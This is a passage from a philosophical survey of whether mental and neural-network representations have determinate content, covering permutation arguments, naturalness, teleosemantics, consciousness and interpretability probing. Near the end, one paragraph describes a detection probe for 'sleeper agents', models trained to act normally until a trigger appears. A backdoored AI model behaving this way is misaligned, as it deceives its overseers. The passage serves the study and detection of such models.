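The two changes cancel out. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, gives the general proof. Let φ be any permutation of the objects. If a name used to refer to *x*, let it refer to φ(*x*), and if a predicate used to apply to *x* in some world, let it apply to φ(*x*) there. Then:

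"F*a*" is true in *w* on the new interpretation

- if and only if the new F applies in *w* to φ(*x*), where *x* is what *a* used to refer to
- if and only if the old F applied in *w* to *x*, because φ never sends two objects to the same one
- if and only if "F*a*" was true in *w* on the old interpretation.

Relations work the same way, with pairs of objects in place of single objects. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "or" keep their truth values because their parts do. "Something is F" keeps its truth value because a permutation neither adds nor removes objects.

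A Russellian now has two candidates for the content of "F*a*": ⟨⟨1⟩, F⟩ and ⟨⟨2⟩, F\*⟩, where F\* is the property of being the object swapped with something that is F. Both consist of one object and one property, and they are true in exactly the same worlds. Similarly, if we swap only Ann and the Eiffel Tower, "Ann is Ben's parent" ascribes to the tower and Ben a relation that holds between them just when Ann is Ben's parent.

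The permutation can even vary from world to world. In Putnam's example, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees in any world that contains both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree. In the remaining worlds, he chooses what the two words apply to so that "A cat is on a mat" is true only if a cat is on a mat. The sentence therefore keeps its truth conditions.

Inferential dispositions can't distinguish these interpretations. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every world where its premises are, and the permutation doesn't change which worlds any sentence is true in. Someone who infers "Something is F" from "F*a*" reasons equally well on both interpretations. Evans's tests don't help either, because they show which sentences depend on a shared state for *a*, and those sentences are the same whatever *a* refers to. Asking what a whole belief indicates doesn't help, since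 whatever indicates that Ann is Ben's parent also indicates the corresponding fact about the tower.

The argument depends on a view of how words get their reference that Williams calls "interpretationism". On this view, we first find out which contents whole sentences have, or which sentences are true, and a word refers to whatever the best theory of these data assigns to it. If something connected each word directly to an object, a theory could fit every sentence and still be wrong about what the words refer to.

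In response to the argument, Davidson accepted that reference is inscrutable. PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* explains that Putnam did not accept this and instead used the argument to reduce metaphysical realism to absurdity. He took realists to hold that even a theory that passed every test we could ever apply might be false.

### Plus, quus and the blunt kite

Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition can look like the same problem. Kripke defines "quus" so that *x* quus *y* is the ordinary sum when both numbers are less than 57, and is 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers less than 57, her answers fit both functions. The puzzle is what makes it true that she meant plus and not quus.

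These candidates differ in truth conditions. "68 + 57 = 125" is true if "+" means plus and false if it means quus. A speaker's disposition to answer 125 is evidence that she means plus. But as sums get harder, people are disposed to give wrong answers or none at all. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, points out that someone who intends to add might respond to a hard sum by putting the homework aside and complaining.

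The disjunction problem also concerns candidates with different truth conditions. When Mia mistakes a blunt kite in bad light for a triangle, a solution has to explain how she can be wrong, which means explaining why her state represents a triangle and not the disjunction "a triangle or a blunt kite in bad light". If it represented the disjunction, she would be right about the kite.

Solving either problem would not answer the permutation argument. Even if we knew exactly which worlds made each of Mia's beliefs true, we could permute the objects and each belief would still be true in the same worlds.

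### Radical interpretation and naturalness

Lewis's best-known reply to Putnam grew out of his work on "radical interpretation", the problem of working out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing any of it beforehand. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter has only behavioural evidence, while Lewis's may use all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers thinks that researchers who try to infer an AI system's beliefs and goals from its internals face a version of Lewis's problem.

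For Lewis, an interpretation has to fit the causes and effects of a person's states. For instance, a state that counts as an intention to raise a hand should normally cause the hand to go up. But *New Work for a Theory of Universals* shows that this fit is not enough, with an argument that swaps worlds instead of objects.

Take two worlds, *u* and *v*, that are alike in everything Mia could observe and everything she would do. In *v*, however, dreadful things happen wherever she isn't looking. On a sensible interpretation, she gives *u* a credence of 0.09 and a value of 10, and gives *v* a credence of 0.01 and a value of −10. Together they contribute

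0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.8

to an expected utility. Now exchange both the credences and the values. The contribution is 0.01 × (−10) + 0.09 × 10, which is again 0.8, and the total credence in the two worlds is still 0.1. Both interpretations therefore predict the same behaviour after the same evidence, although on the second Mia thinks the unseen horrors much more likely than their absence, and likes them.

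This result suggests that indeterminacy is a problem for unstructured content too. Swapping worlds changes which sets of worlds are the contents of Mia's beliefs, so a defender of unstructured content also needs something besides fit to determine those contents.

Lewis turns here to his requirement that people's beliefs and desires be reasonable, which includes a presumption that people think in terms of fairly natural properties. Things that share a natural property are objectively alike, as pieces of silver are. An unnatural property, such as Nelson Goodman's "grue", groups things that have little in common. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Lewis thought that physics discovers the perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these.

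Naturalness is one consideration among several. Someone can decide to calculate with quus to tease philosophers, but doing so takes special effort. Without special evidence that she has done so, plus is the better interpretation, because quus is "worse by a disjunction".

When applied to words, this idea is often called reference magnetism, as if natural properties attracted words. Lewis used it in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) to answer the argument from reinterpretation. Williams explains how it works against permutations. The only general way to define F\* is to define F and then add that F\* applies to the objects swapped with the Fs. If the definition of F takes *n* symbols, the definition of F\* takes at least *n* + 1, so the standard interpretation is simpler.

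Williams adds that Lewis has no guarantee of this result. F\* might have a short definition that doesn't mention F, for example if the universe were symmetrical and the permutation swapped each thing with its mirror image. Naturalness also does little to favour rabbits over undetached rabbit parts, which Lewis concedes in a footnote seem "only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves". He was prepared to accept moderate indeterminacy.

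### Words that refer to numbers

Williams's main objection is that naturalness could select a thoroughly wrong interpretation. He considers a form of interpretationism on which the data are the platitudes everybody accepts, and the correct interpretation is the simplest one that makes them true. Leon Henkin proved that any consistent theory has an interpretation that makes it true, and that one can build it from any objects, provided there are the right number of them.

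Suppose the whole theory consists of "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". Let the only objects be the numbers 0 and 1, and let "dog" apply only to 0. Then both sentences are true. If everyday platitudes are consistent with there being only finitely many things, one could make them all true in the same way, using a very long list of which numbers each word applies to. Say that the list takes *m* symbols.

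The length of this list doesn't depend on physics, but a definition of "dog" in terms of fundamental physical properties would get longer if quarks consisted of smaller particles, and longer again with each further layer. In a world with enough layers, the ordinary interpretation would take more than *m* symbols, and the numerical one would count as correct. People there would live as we do, but their word "dog" would refer to a number. Williams calls such worlds "Pythagorean" and sees no reason to be confident that ours isn't one of them.

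Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, replies that the argument wrongly treats the numerical interpretation as independent of fundamental properties and relations. Another response is to allow that some large-scale properties are natural in their own right, however many layers of particles lie beneath them. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, calls this "macronaturalism".

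The objection is also less threatening if the data include the truth conditions of sentences. The numerical interpretation has to make "Something is a dog" true, but it doesn't have to do so in the same worlds as the ordinary interpretation does. In the two-number example, the sentence would be true even in a world without dogs. Williams leaves open whether a similar argument would work against Lewis's other account of language, which starts by pairing sentences with sets of worlds.

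In *Against magnetism*, Wolfgang Schwarz finds no evidence that Lewis ever endorsed the theory that Williams criticises, and argues that Lewis's own account of language gives good reasons to reject it. In a later blog post, Schwarz complains that the theory ignores the conventions on which Lewis thought linguistic meaning rests, and makes the meanings of words obscure to the people who use them. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree with Schwarz about what Lewis thought. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson gives naturalness a more limited role, in which it affects meaning only by affecting what it is rational to believe and want.

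On Weatherson's reading of Lewis, naturalness helps to explain why we should attribute beliefs about green things to people rather than beliefs about grue things. Those beliefs are true in different worlds, so it doesn't follow that naturalness also determines which parts a belief's content has when the candidates are true in the same worlds. Lewis didn't face that question, since he did not think the contents of beliefs had parts. A structured theorist who wants naturalness to determine the parts needs her own argument that it does.

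### Are sides more natural than angles?

Even if naturalness can choose between constituents, it isn't much help with Mia's belief that her figure has three sides. One could define a corner as a point where two sides meet, or a side as a line between two neighbouring corners. Which definition is longer depends on whether one starts with sides or corners. And unlike grue, neither having three sides nor having three corners groups things that have little in common.

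If properties are sets of possible things, as Lewis thought, we may not be able to ask whether being three-sided is more natural than being three-angled, because the three-sided and the three-angled simple polygons form one set with one degree of naturalness. A theorist who wants to compare two properties here has to distinguish properties more finely than Lewis did.

Even if sides turned out to be slightly more natural than corners, the child who counted the frame's corners and not its sides would still have a belief with the same truth conditions as Mia's. Naturalness would favour a belief about sides for both children, so something about the child who counted corners would have to override it. Evidence about each child, rather than naturalness, would then distinguish their beliefs. Naturalness is a poor way to explain how two people's contents differ, though it could plausibly exclude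 contents that nobody would ever have.

Similarly, in the case of Ann and Ben, naturalness counts against the bizarre relation involving the Eiffel Tower, but PARENT-OF and CHILD-OF are equally natural because each is the reverse of the other.

### Is a causal constraint "just more theory"?

An obvious response to the permutation argument is that "Ann" refers to Ann because she, and not the Eiffel Tower, is the source of our use of the name. Putnam replied that this is just more theory. We can add "Ann is the source of our use of 'Ann'" to our other beliefs and permute the whole collection. The new sentence is still true, with "Ann" referring to the tower and "is the source of" standing for a relation permuted to match.

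Lewis, following Michael Devitt, answered that this misunderstands the proposal. Under the proposed constraint, a correct interpretation must assign to "Ann" the actual source of our use of the name. Making a sentence about sources come out true isn't enough. Similarly, if a lock opens only for a key of a certain shape, reinterpreting the word "shape" could make "This key has the right shape" true of the wrong key, but that key still wouldn't open the lock.

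Lewis suggests that Putnam's reply has seemed convincing because the rules of debate favour the sceptic. Whenever someone proposes a constraint, the sceptic can ask what fixes the reference of the words in the proposal. Answering with the same constraint seems to beg the question, and any other answer invites the same challenge. The sceptic can't lose such a debate, but the constraint may still hold.

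A deeper reason is the view that words mean what they do because we decided they should. If so, we could impose a constraint on reference only by saying or thinking something, which would be open to reinterpretation too. Lewis concludes that reference can't be entirely up to us. This is easy to accept for the simplest cases of representation, such as tree rings, which indicate a tree's age although the tree has no view about what they indicate.

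Putnam nevertheless exempted from his argument philosophers who believe in a special power of grasping things directly, and criticised them only for being unscientific. Lewis saw no reason for the exemption, because if one can reinterpret "is the source of", one can also reinterpret "grasps".

Lewis is right that a constraint only has to hold, and that nobody needs to believe it does. But this doesn't show that any particular constraint holds. Lewis thought it obvious that our words have fairly determinate reference, and inferred that some constraint must give it to them. Davidson, who was content with inscrutable reference, would not have granted that premise. Lewis also doubted that the constraint was causal, because he thought causes help to fix reference mainly through our descriptions of things, such as "the person I met under that name". That is partly why he turned to naturalness.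 Others appeal to a state's biological function or to conscious experience.

A causal constraint would exclude the Eiffel Tower, but it would not obviously exclude rabbit parts, because a rabbit causes someone to say "Gavagai" through its visible parts. Williams accepts that Quine's argument about rabbits may threaten even a causal theory of reference. Such a theory also does not help distinguish PARENT-OF from CHILD-OF, because whatever made Ann Ben's parent also made Ben her child.

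## History, function and consciousness as ways to settle content

Two people can have the same dispositions and still refer to different things. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person there would have said and done the same things with the word "water" as her counterpart here. But her word referred to XYZ, because that was what the people around her had always applied it to. If Putnam was right, a believer's past can settle what her beliefs are about when her present dispositions don't.

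### Where a word comes from

On Kripke's simplified picture, someone introduces a name for an object, and other speakers pick the name up from one another in a chain. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with Luke, who has read nothing about Peano except the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". It was Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, although his one substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel. His word refers to Peano because his community's use of it leads back to Peano.

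This excludes the permuted interpretations, since no chain of speakers leads from the name "Ann" back to the Eiffel Tower. It is much less useful for distinguishing sides from angles. The word "triangle" comes from the Latin for "three-angled", but every figure people pointed at when teaching the word also had three sides. The chain leads back to the figures without showing which of their features the speakers had in mind. Philosophers call this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as". The separate words "side" and "angle" are easier to distinguish, because people also talk about the sides of open figures and of streets, so history can explain why Mia's word "side" refers to sides. But it can't show which belief she has when she looks at a figure and says nothing, and it doesn't apply to the pigeon.

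Philosophers have used the same idea to explain how a neural network's output could be about anything. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary network called SmartCredit. It gives Lucie, a mortgage applicant, a score of 550 out of 1,000, and the bank turns her down. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The network's calculations don't determine this, because with other training data the same program might have assessed political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever appeal instead to its history. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors. Cappelen and Dever think that existing theories of reference are too closely modelled on human speakers, so they adapt Kripke's to suit such systems.

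Mandelkern and Linzen think that the standard theory may apply as it is. A language model that learns "Peano" from the sentence Luke read learns from symbols with a history of use, and its word inherits that history if the model belongs to the linguistic community. They compare the model with Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to write messages on it. Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models also belong to the community.

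The main objection rests on Kripke's requirement that a speaker intend to use a name for whatever the person she got it from used it for. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) cites this requirement against Mandelkern and Linzen, who had already replied that the intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to things without any clear idea of a linguistic community. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report two other replies. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design fills the role of the intention, because its designers built it to continue earlier patterns of use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition is enough to pass reference on.

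Structured content requires more than words that refer, because causal history can provide the constituents of a content without providing their arrangement. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider a simple program that copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word keeps its meaning because it was copied from a meaningful word. But if the program happens to produce "Ann", "loves" and "Ben" in that order, it does not seem to have produced a meaningful sentence.

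A model's history may also be too varied to settle what its words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a model may belong to many linguistic communities at once, since its training text comes from many, and that this could make its reference highly indeterminate. They add that the same is true of human speakers on a smaller scale.

### What a state is for

Teleological theories of content, or teleosemantics, use a different part of a state's past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, they hold that a state's content depends on functions, and most of them take a thing's function to be what evolution or a similar process selected it for. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

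Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, gives the core of such a theory in two steps:

1. A state R represents a situation S if and only if the mechanism that produces R has the function of producing it when S obtains.
2. The mechanism has this function if and only if selection favoured it because it produced R when S obtained.

The theory allows for error. If Mia acquired her triangle state because it helped her deal with triangles, she is wrong when a blunt kite triggers it, even if she makes this mistake every time the light is bad.

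Versions of the theory differ over how to identify the function. Ruth Millikan looks at how the rest of the organism uses a state and asks what had to be true for that use to succeed. Karen Neander looks at what the mechanism was selected to respond to. Nicholas Shea counts learning from feedback and contributing to a system's own survival, along with natural selection, as sources of function.

On accounts that appeal to history, function or consciousness, present dispositions are not enough to fix content. Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of him. The copy has all his dispositions but no history, so classical versions of teleosemantics imply that its states have no content. Many people find this hard to believe. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Shea's version as a response, because it relaxes the link with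 evolution.

Fodor objects that selection can't distinguish properties that always occur together. A leopard frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past, and where frogs evolved, such things were usually flies. The state that triggers the tongue might therefore represent a fly, a small dark moving thing, or food. Whichever it represents, the frogs catch the same meals and leave the same number of offspring.

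The usual reply is that selection is *for* the properties that cause success. Elliott Sober illustrated this with a child's toy in which balls fall through layers of holes that get smaller towards the bottom. After some shaking, the balls at the bottom are all small and all red. The toy has selected red balls, but it has selected *for* smallness, because their size let them through. Proponents of the reply argue that the frog's mechanism would not have evolved if the small dark things had been pellets, and that if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a mechanism that responded to red triangles. They conclude that the frog's state represents flies.

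Goode and Griffiths objected that this reasoning would give the same content to every state that natural selection has produced. If flies had not increased the frogs' fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did, so by the same test the frog's state, like all the others, represents "a fitness-enhancing thing". Artiga argues that both the reply and this objection misuse Sober's distinction.

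### Can selection distinguish sides from angles?

The candidate contents for the frog's state differ in truth conditions, because a pellet is not a fly. But applying the test to Mia's figure means considering what would have happened if simple polygons had had three sides without having three angles, which is impossible. On the standard theory of counterfactual conditionals, anything follows from an impossible supposition. It is then trivially true both that her triangle state would have developed and that it wouldn't have, so the test gives no result.

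A defender of the reply could ask directly which property was the cause, which leads back to the question about Sober's triangle machine. If being three-sided and being three-angled are one property, selection can't favor one over the other. We don't have to settle whether they are, because the figure's sides and corners can differ as causes even if those properties can't. Sides and corners are different things in different places, and a finger running along a side touches the corners only at the ends.

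Sides can also be distinguished from angles in open figures, which have fewer angles than sides. Suppose Mia learned to count sides on both open and closed figures, and her teacher corrected her mistakes. Then the state she uses for sides has the function of tracking sides, and it keeps that function when it is part of a belief about a polygon. So function can determine that her belief is about sides rather than angles.

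This works only if the belief's vehicle has a separate part for sides and that part has a history with other shapes. For a pigeon trained entirely on closed figures, the result depends on the version of the theory. Neander's version favours sides if the bird's visual system works by detecting edges. On Millikan's version, content depends on what had to be so for the pecking to earn food. The figure had to be a triangle, which favours neither sides nor angles.

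Function also excludes the Eiffel Tower, since nothing about the tower explains why Mia's dealings with Ann have gone well. Rabbit parts are harder to exclude, because anything that gets a hunter a rabbit also gets him its parts. A history of success could favour PARENT-OF over CHILD-OF only if the two relations contributed to it differently. A Fregean who takes these to be two contents can't expect much help, since teleological theories, according to the encyclopedia, generally aim to explain what a state refers to and not its mode of presentation.

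Some defenders of teleosemantics accept a degree of indeterminacy. Bergman compares it to vagueness and argues that it need not spread from simple representations, such as the frog's, to beliefs. The example of the open figures suggests one reason it might not spread. A state used in many different beliefs has a more varied history than one with a single use, so its function can be more specific.

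### Whether training counts as selection

Training also shapes a neural network's states according to their results. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training with evolution, since weights that reduce prediction errors tend to persist, as useful traits do. Unlike random mutation, training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. This difference matters less for theories like Shea's, which already count learning from feedback as a source of function.

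It is harder to say what training selects for. In the first phase of training, a language model succeeds when it predicts the next word, whether or not the text is true. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept that this function seems to concern language and not the world, but they argue that models acquire functions that concern the world in a later phase, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, and further training makes answers like the highly ranked ones more likely. States survive this training partly because they help to produce true answers, so a model that gives a false answer has failed at something it is supposed to do.

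*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, disagrees. It concludes that after the first phase of training a model's activations represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards human beliefs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly objects that a model derives its connection with the world from the people who rate it. He thinks teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that feed and flee, and that it explains much less about systems selected for producing acceptable language.

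Fodor's problem arises here too, because the answers that raters reward are usually both true and seem true to the raters. When an answer has only one of these properties, raters reward it if it seems true to them. If most of them believe a popular myth, the model learns to repeat it. The same doubt applies to SmartCredit, whose score might represent Lucie's creditworthiness or the score that an assessor would have given her. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that developers consult raters because their opinions tend to be true, so satisfying raters is a means of being accurate, just as responding to dark dots is the frog's means of catching flies. That answer is stronger when raters check the facts. It is stronger still for robots whose training depends on whether their actions succeed, which Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss in a later post about their paper.

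Rewarding truth doesn't settle the content in the sides/angles example. "The figure has three sides" and "The figure has three angles" are both true of any triangle, so raters who care only about truth will reward both. Training a model to predict words does separate the two representations, because "side" and "angle" occur in different sentences. But on the ICML paper's view of this first phase of training, both represent patterns of words, and neither is about the figure. If later training makes the model represent human beliefs, its contents can be no more determinate in this respect than the raters' own. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that a model's contents don't match human concepts at all, in which case "three sides" and "three angles" might both misdescribe what the model represents.

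### Consciousness and aspects

Some philosophers think these proposals all leave out what makes content determinate. In 1987, John Searle replied to Quine that he knew perfectly well that by "rabbit" he meant rabbits, not undetached rabbit parts. He concluded that if a speaker's behaviour left that open, there must be more to meaning than behaviour.

Searle developed the idea in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) with the notion of aspectual shape. A thought presents its object under some aspects and not others. For example, someone who has never heard of hydrogen can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O.

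1. Every belief and desire has an aspectual shape.
2. Facts about behaviour and the brain that an outside observer could establish (third-person facts) are not enough to constitute an aspectual shape.
3. While a belief is unconscious, nothing exists of it except facts of this kind.
4. People do have unconscious beliefs, which therefore have aspectual shapes.
5. So an unconscious belief has its aspectual shape only because it could become conscious.

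The argument depends mostly on the second premise. This premise is plausible for behaviour alone, as the case of the rabbit shows, but less plausible for the brain, since Mia's brain might have separate parts for sides and angles, with different connections and histories. Searle would say these are only evidence of how she thinks of the figure. But someone who thinks aspectual shape consists in such connections will want an argument that they are evidence of something further.

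His conclusion also relies on an inner disposition, since Mia's belief about the frame while she is asleep is a brain state that could cause a conscious thought. But the same state may be able to cause either a thought about three sides or a thought about three angles. After her lesson, Mia will think of three sides if someone wakes her and asks about sides, and of three angles if they ask about angles. The capacity to produce conscious thoughts then does not determine a single content for the belief she has while asleep.

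In 2002, Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended a broader view that philosophers now call phenomenal intentionality. They argued that one kind of content depends only on what it is like to have an experience or a thought. A brain in a vat with exactly your experiences would share this kind of content, even if its history and the causes of its experiences were completely different. They applied the view to Quine's example, claiming that thinking that rabbits have tails is a different experience from thinking the corresponding thing about collections of rabbit parts.

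Horgan and George Graham later turned this into an argument about determinacy. They start from the premises that some of our thoughts plainly have determinate content, and that causal connections, functions and patterns of inference always fit several candidate contents. They conclude that something else must make the content determinate, and they hold that this is the character of conscious experience.

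A follower of Quine or Davidson will question the first step. When Mia reflects on her own thought, she judges that it is about Ann, not the Eiffel Tower, but an interpreter can permute the reference of this judgement too. As Lewis's reply to Putnam showed, experience could still fix reference, but Mia's confidence that she is thinking about Ann would not be independent evidence that experience does so.

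It is also unclear how experience could settle whether a belief is about sides or angles. A mental image of a triangle shows both. If Mia says "three sides" to herself, she experiences the sound of the words, but the sound can't determine what they refer to, and a French child may have the same belief while saying different words to herself. Attention is more promising, because looking along the edges of a figure is a different experience from looking at its corners, and the first is naturally connected with a belief about sides. But attention also has causes and effects, which would distinguish the two beliefs whether or not the experience did. And there seems to be no comparable difference in experience between believing that Ann is Ben's parent and believing that Ben is Ann's child, apart from the order in which the two people come to mind.

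Adam Pautz gives experience a less direct role. On his account, sensory experiences have content in their own right and so give people evidence. What a person believes and desires is determined by the interpretation that makes the best sense of that person given this evidence, much as in Lewis's theory. The account doesn't require every thought to have its own distinctive feel, and it allows for unconscious beliefs. But Mia's experience presents a figure with three sides and three angles, so it is evidence for both candidates.

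If Searle is right, a network that could never have a conscious thought has no states with aspectual shape, so "the network believes that the figure has three sides" is at best a useful manner of speaking. Horgan and Graham's argument implies that such a network has no determinate content, whatever we learn about its training and mechanisms. On either view, anyone who is unsure whether a network is conscious should be equally unsure whether its contents are determinate.

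### Measuring ambiguity

Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, turns part of this argument into an experiment. Lässig starts from the idea that if experience depends only on the brain, a brain state can't be the experience of a red square under one interpretation and of a green triangle under another. A string of bits, by contrast, can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that opens it. Lässig measures ambiguity as the conditional entropy H(*I*|*R*), the uncertainty about the interpretation *I* that remains once the representation *R* is known. The ambiguity is 0 if only one interpretation is possible, 1 bit if two are equally likely, and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if ten are equally likely.

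The hypothesis is that relations among a network's units can reduce this uncertainty. Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with one output unit for each digit from 0 to 9. Lässig then shuffled a network's output units and tried to match each one to its digit, using only how similar the units' incoming weights were to one another. For each of the 3,628,800 possible orderings of the units, Lässig compared the pattern of similarities with the average pattern in five networks whose units were already labelled.

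For networks trained in the standard way, this method identified 38% of the units correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. For networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, it identified all of them. The two kinds of network were almost equally good at recognising digits, so we can't tell from a network's accuracy how ambiguous its units are by this measure.

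Lässig considers the objection that the labelled networks are themselves an external code, and replies that the method discovers a structure the networks share, since it also works between networks with different numbers of units. That is a good reason to think the structure is there, but it shows only which unit in one network corresponds to which unit in another. If someone had swapped the labels "3" and "8" on the five reference networks, the method would have matched the same units and returned the swapped labels with the same confidence. Something outside the pattern of similarities still has to connect that pattern with digits. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that a mapping between a network's states and some part of the world is so easy to find that it can't fix content without causes and history.

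Even the matching works only if the pattern of similarities is asymmetric. When Lässig kept only two of the ten units, accuracy fell to chance, because swapping two units doesn't change how similar they are to each other. A network trained on simple polygons, with one output unit for "three-sided" and another for "three-angled", would have the same problem. The two units would receive the same training signal for every figure, so any difference between their weights would come from their random starting values. The pattern of similarities would therefore give no systematic reason to label one unit "three-sided" rather than the other.

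## Attributing concepts to neural networks

Lässig's method works only if someone has already labelled the units of other networks. Researchers more often start with a trained network and a concept they have chosen, such as grammatical number or happiness, and look for an internal state that represents it. Chalmers calls this conceptual interpretability. He distinguishes it from finding out what a system believes or wants, because if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a system, it could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

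### Information and use

Most attributions of concepts rest on two tests. A pattern of activation passes the information test if it carries information about a property, as smoke carries information about fire. It passes the use test if the network relies on that information to do its task. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed both tests in 2023 and added that the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) compare their own criteria with hers, and both leave out the misrepresentation requirement. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on networks' inner workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count something as a feature for a concept only if it both predicts the concept's presence and has a causal effect on it.

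Millière and Buckner illustrate the tests with grammatical number. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a good language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. To apply the information test, a researcher trains a probe to tell from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural. To apply the use test, she removes this information from the activations and checks whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects.

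The model's mistakes provide a further check. Suppose the model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If the probe classifies the activations as plural, and pushing them towards singular corrects the verb, the model probably went wrong because it misrepresented the subject as plural. Millière and Buckner add that this check presupposes a theory of what the activations are supposed to represent, such as one that treats training as a kind of selection.

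The information test alone is very easy to pass. A network computes its activations from its input, so they can't carry more information about a property than the input does. If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations carry exactly as much. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses this argument to conclude that a language model's activations contain as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. By the same reasoning, the activations produced by a picture of a triangle carry information about the triangle's sides, angles and area, and about whether it has a prime number of corners.

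Researchers therefore ask how easily a probe can extract the information. If only a complicated probe succeeds, the probe may have learned to compute the property itself. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing the results with a "control task", in which the researcher assigns labels at random and trains the same kind of probe on them. If a probe gets 97% of the real labels right and 95% of the random ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its own capacity to memorise.

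### Equal labels give equal probes

Suppose a network sorts pictures of simple polygons, and a researcher wants to know whether it represents three-sidedness.

1. She shows it *N* pictures and records the activations *h*ᵢ that each picture produces in one layer.
2. She labels each picture *y*ᵢ = 1 if the figure has three sides and *y*ᵢ = 0 if it doesn't.
3. She chooses a kind of probe, *f*_θ, which turns activations into a probability. The numbers θ determine how it does so.
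4. She adjusts θ to reduce the average loss, a measure of how far the probabilities are from the labels:

   *L*(θ) = (1/*N*) Σ ℓ(*f*_θ(*h*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

5. She tests the probe on new pictures.

The property of having three sides enters this procedure only through the labels. *Conditional probing* (2021) formally sets out the data for fitting a probe as just pairs of an input and a label. If she had labelled the pictures by whether the figure had three angles, every *y*ᵢ would have been the same. The two losses would then be equal for every θ, so the same values of θ would minimise both. A probe trained from the same starting point would also go through the same steps and get the same score on new polygons.

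A small example shows the equality and how to break it. Let the activation be a single number, *h*, and let the probe give probability 1/(1 + e^−*h*) that the label is 1. The loss for each figure is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the probe gave the correct label.

| Figure | *h* | Three sides? | Loss | Three angles? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle A | 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 |
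| Triangle B | 1.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Square | −1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Pentagon | −2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Three sticks with a gap | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 1.31 |

For the four polygons, the average loss is 0.19 with either set of labels. Adding the three sticks raises the average to 0.22 with the side labels and 0.42 with the angle labels. The result now favours sides because the data include a figure that is not a polygon.

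Without such a figure, refining the probing method doesn't help. A penalty on complicated probes depends on θ, not on what the labels mean, and control tasks use random labels whatever the real labels mean. *DirectProbe* (2021) avoids choosing one classifier by studying every boundary that correctly separates the labelled activations, but the set of such boundaries doesn't depend on what the labels mean either. The network's mistakes don't help, because if it classifies a blunt kite as a triangle, it is wrong about both the number of sides and the number of angles.

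The researcher could erase the middle of each side in some pictures and the corners in others. If the network still recognised triangles from their corners alone, she would learn which part of a picture causes the state. As with the frog, this would not settle what the state represents, since the network might respond to corners as a sign that a triangle is present.

This limit doesn't matter for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues designed for "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues used as a direction the difference between a model's average activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Scores along this direction separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 99%, which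 means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Someone who only wants a warning can use the probe without knowing which of several equivalent properties the direction represents.

### Changing the activations

Steering is one common intervention. A researcher records a layer's activations for two groups of inputs, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. This gives a steering vector *v*. While the network processes a new input, she replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the push, and observes how the output changes. Amnesic probing instead removes information. It takes the direction *w* that a probe has found and subtracts the part of *h* that lies along it:

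*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

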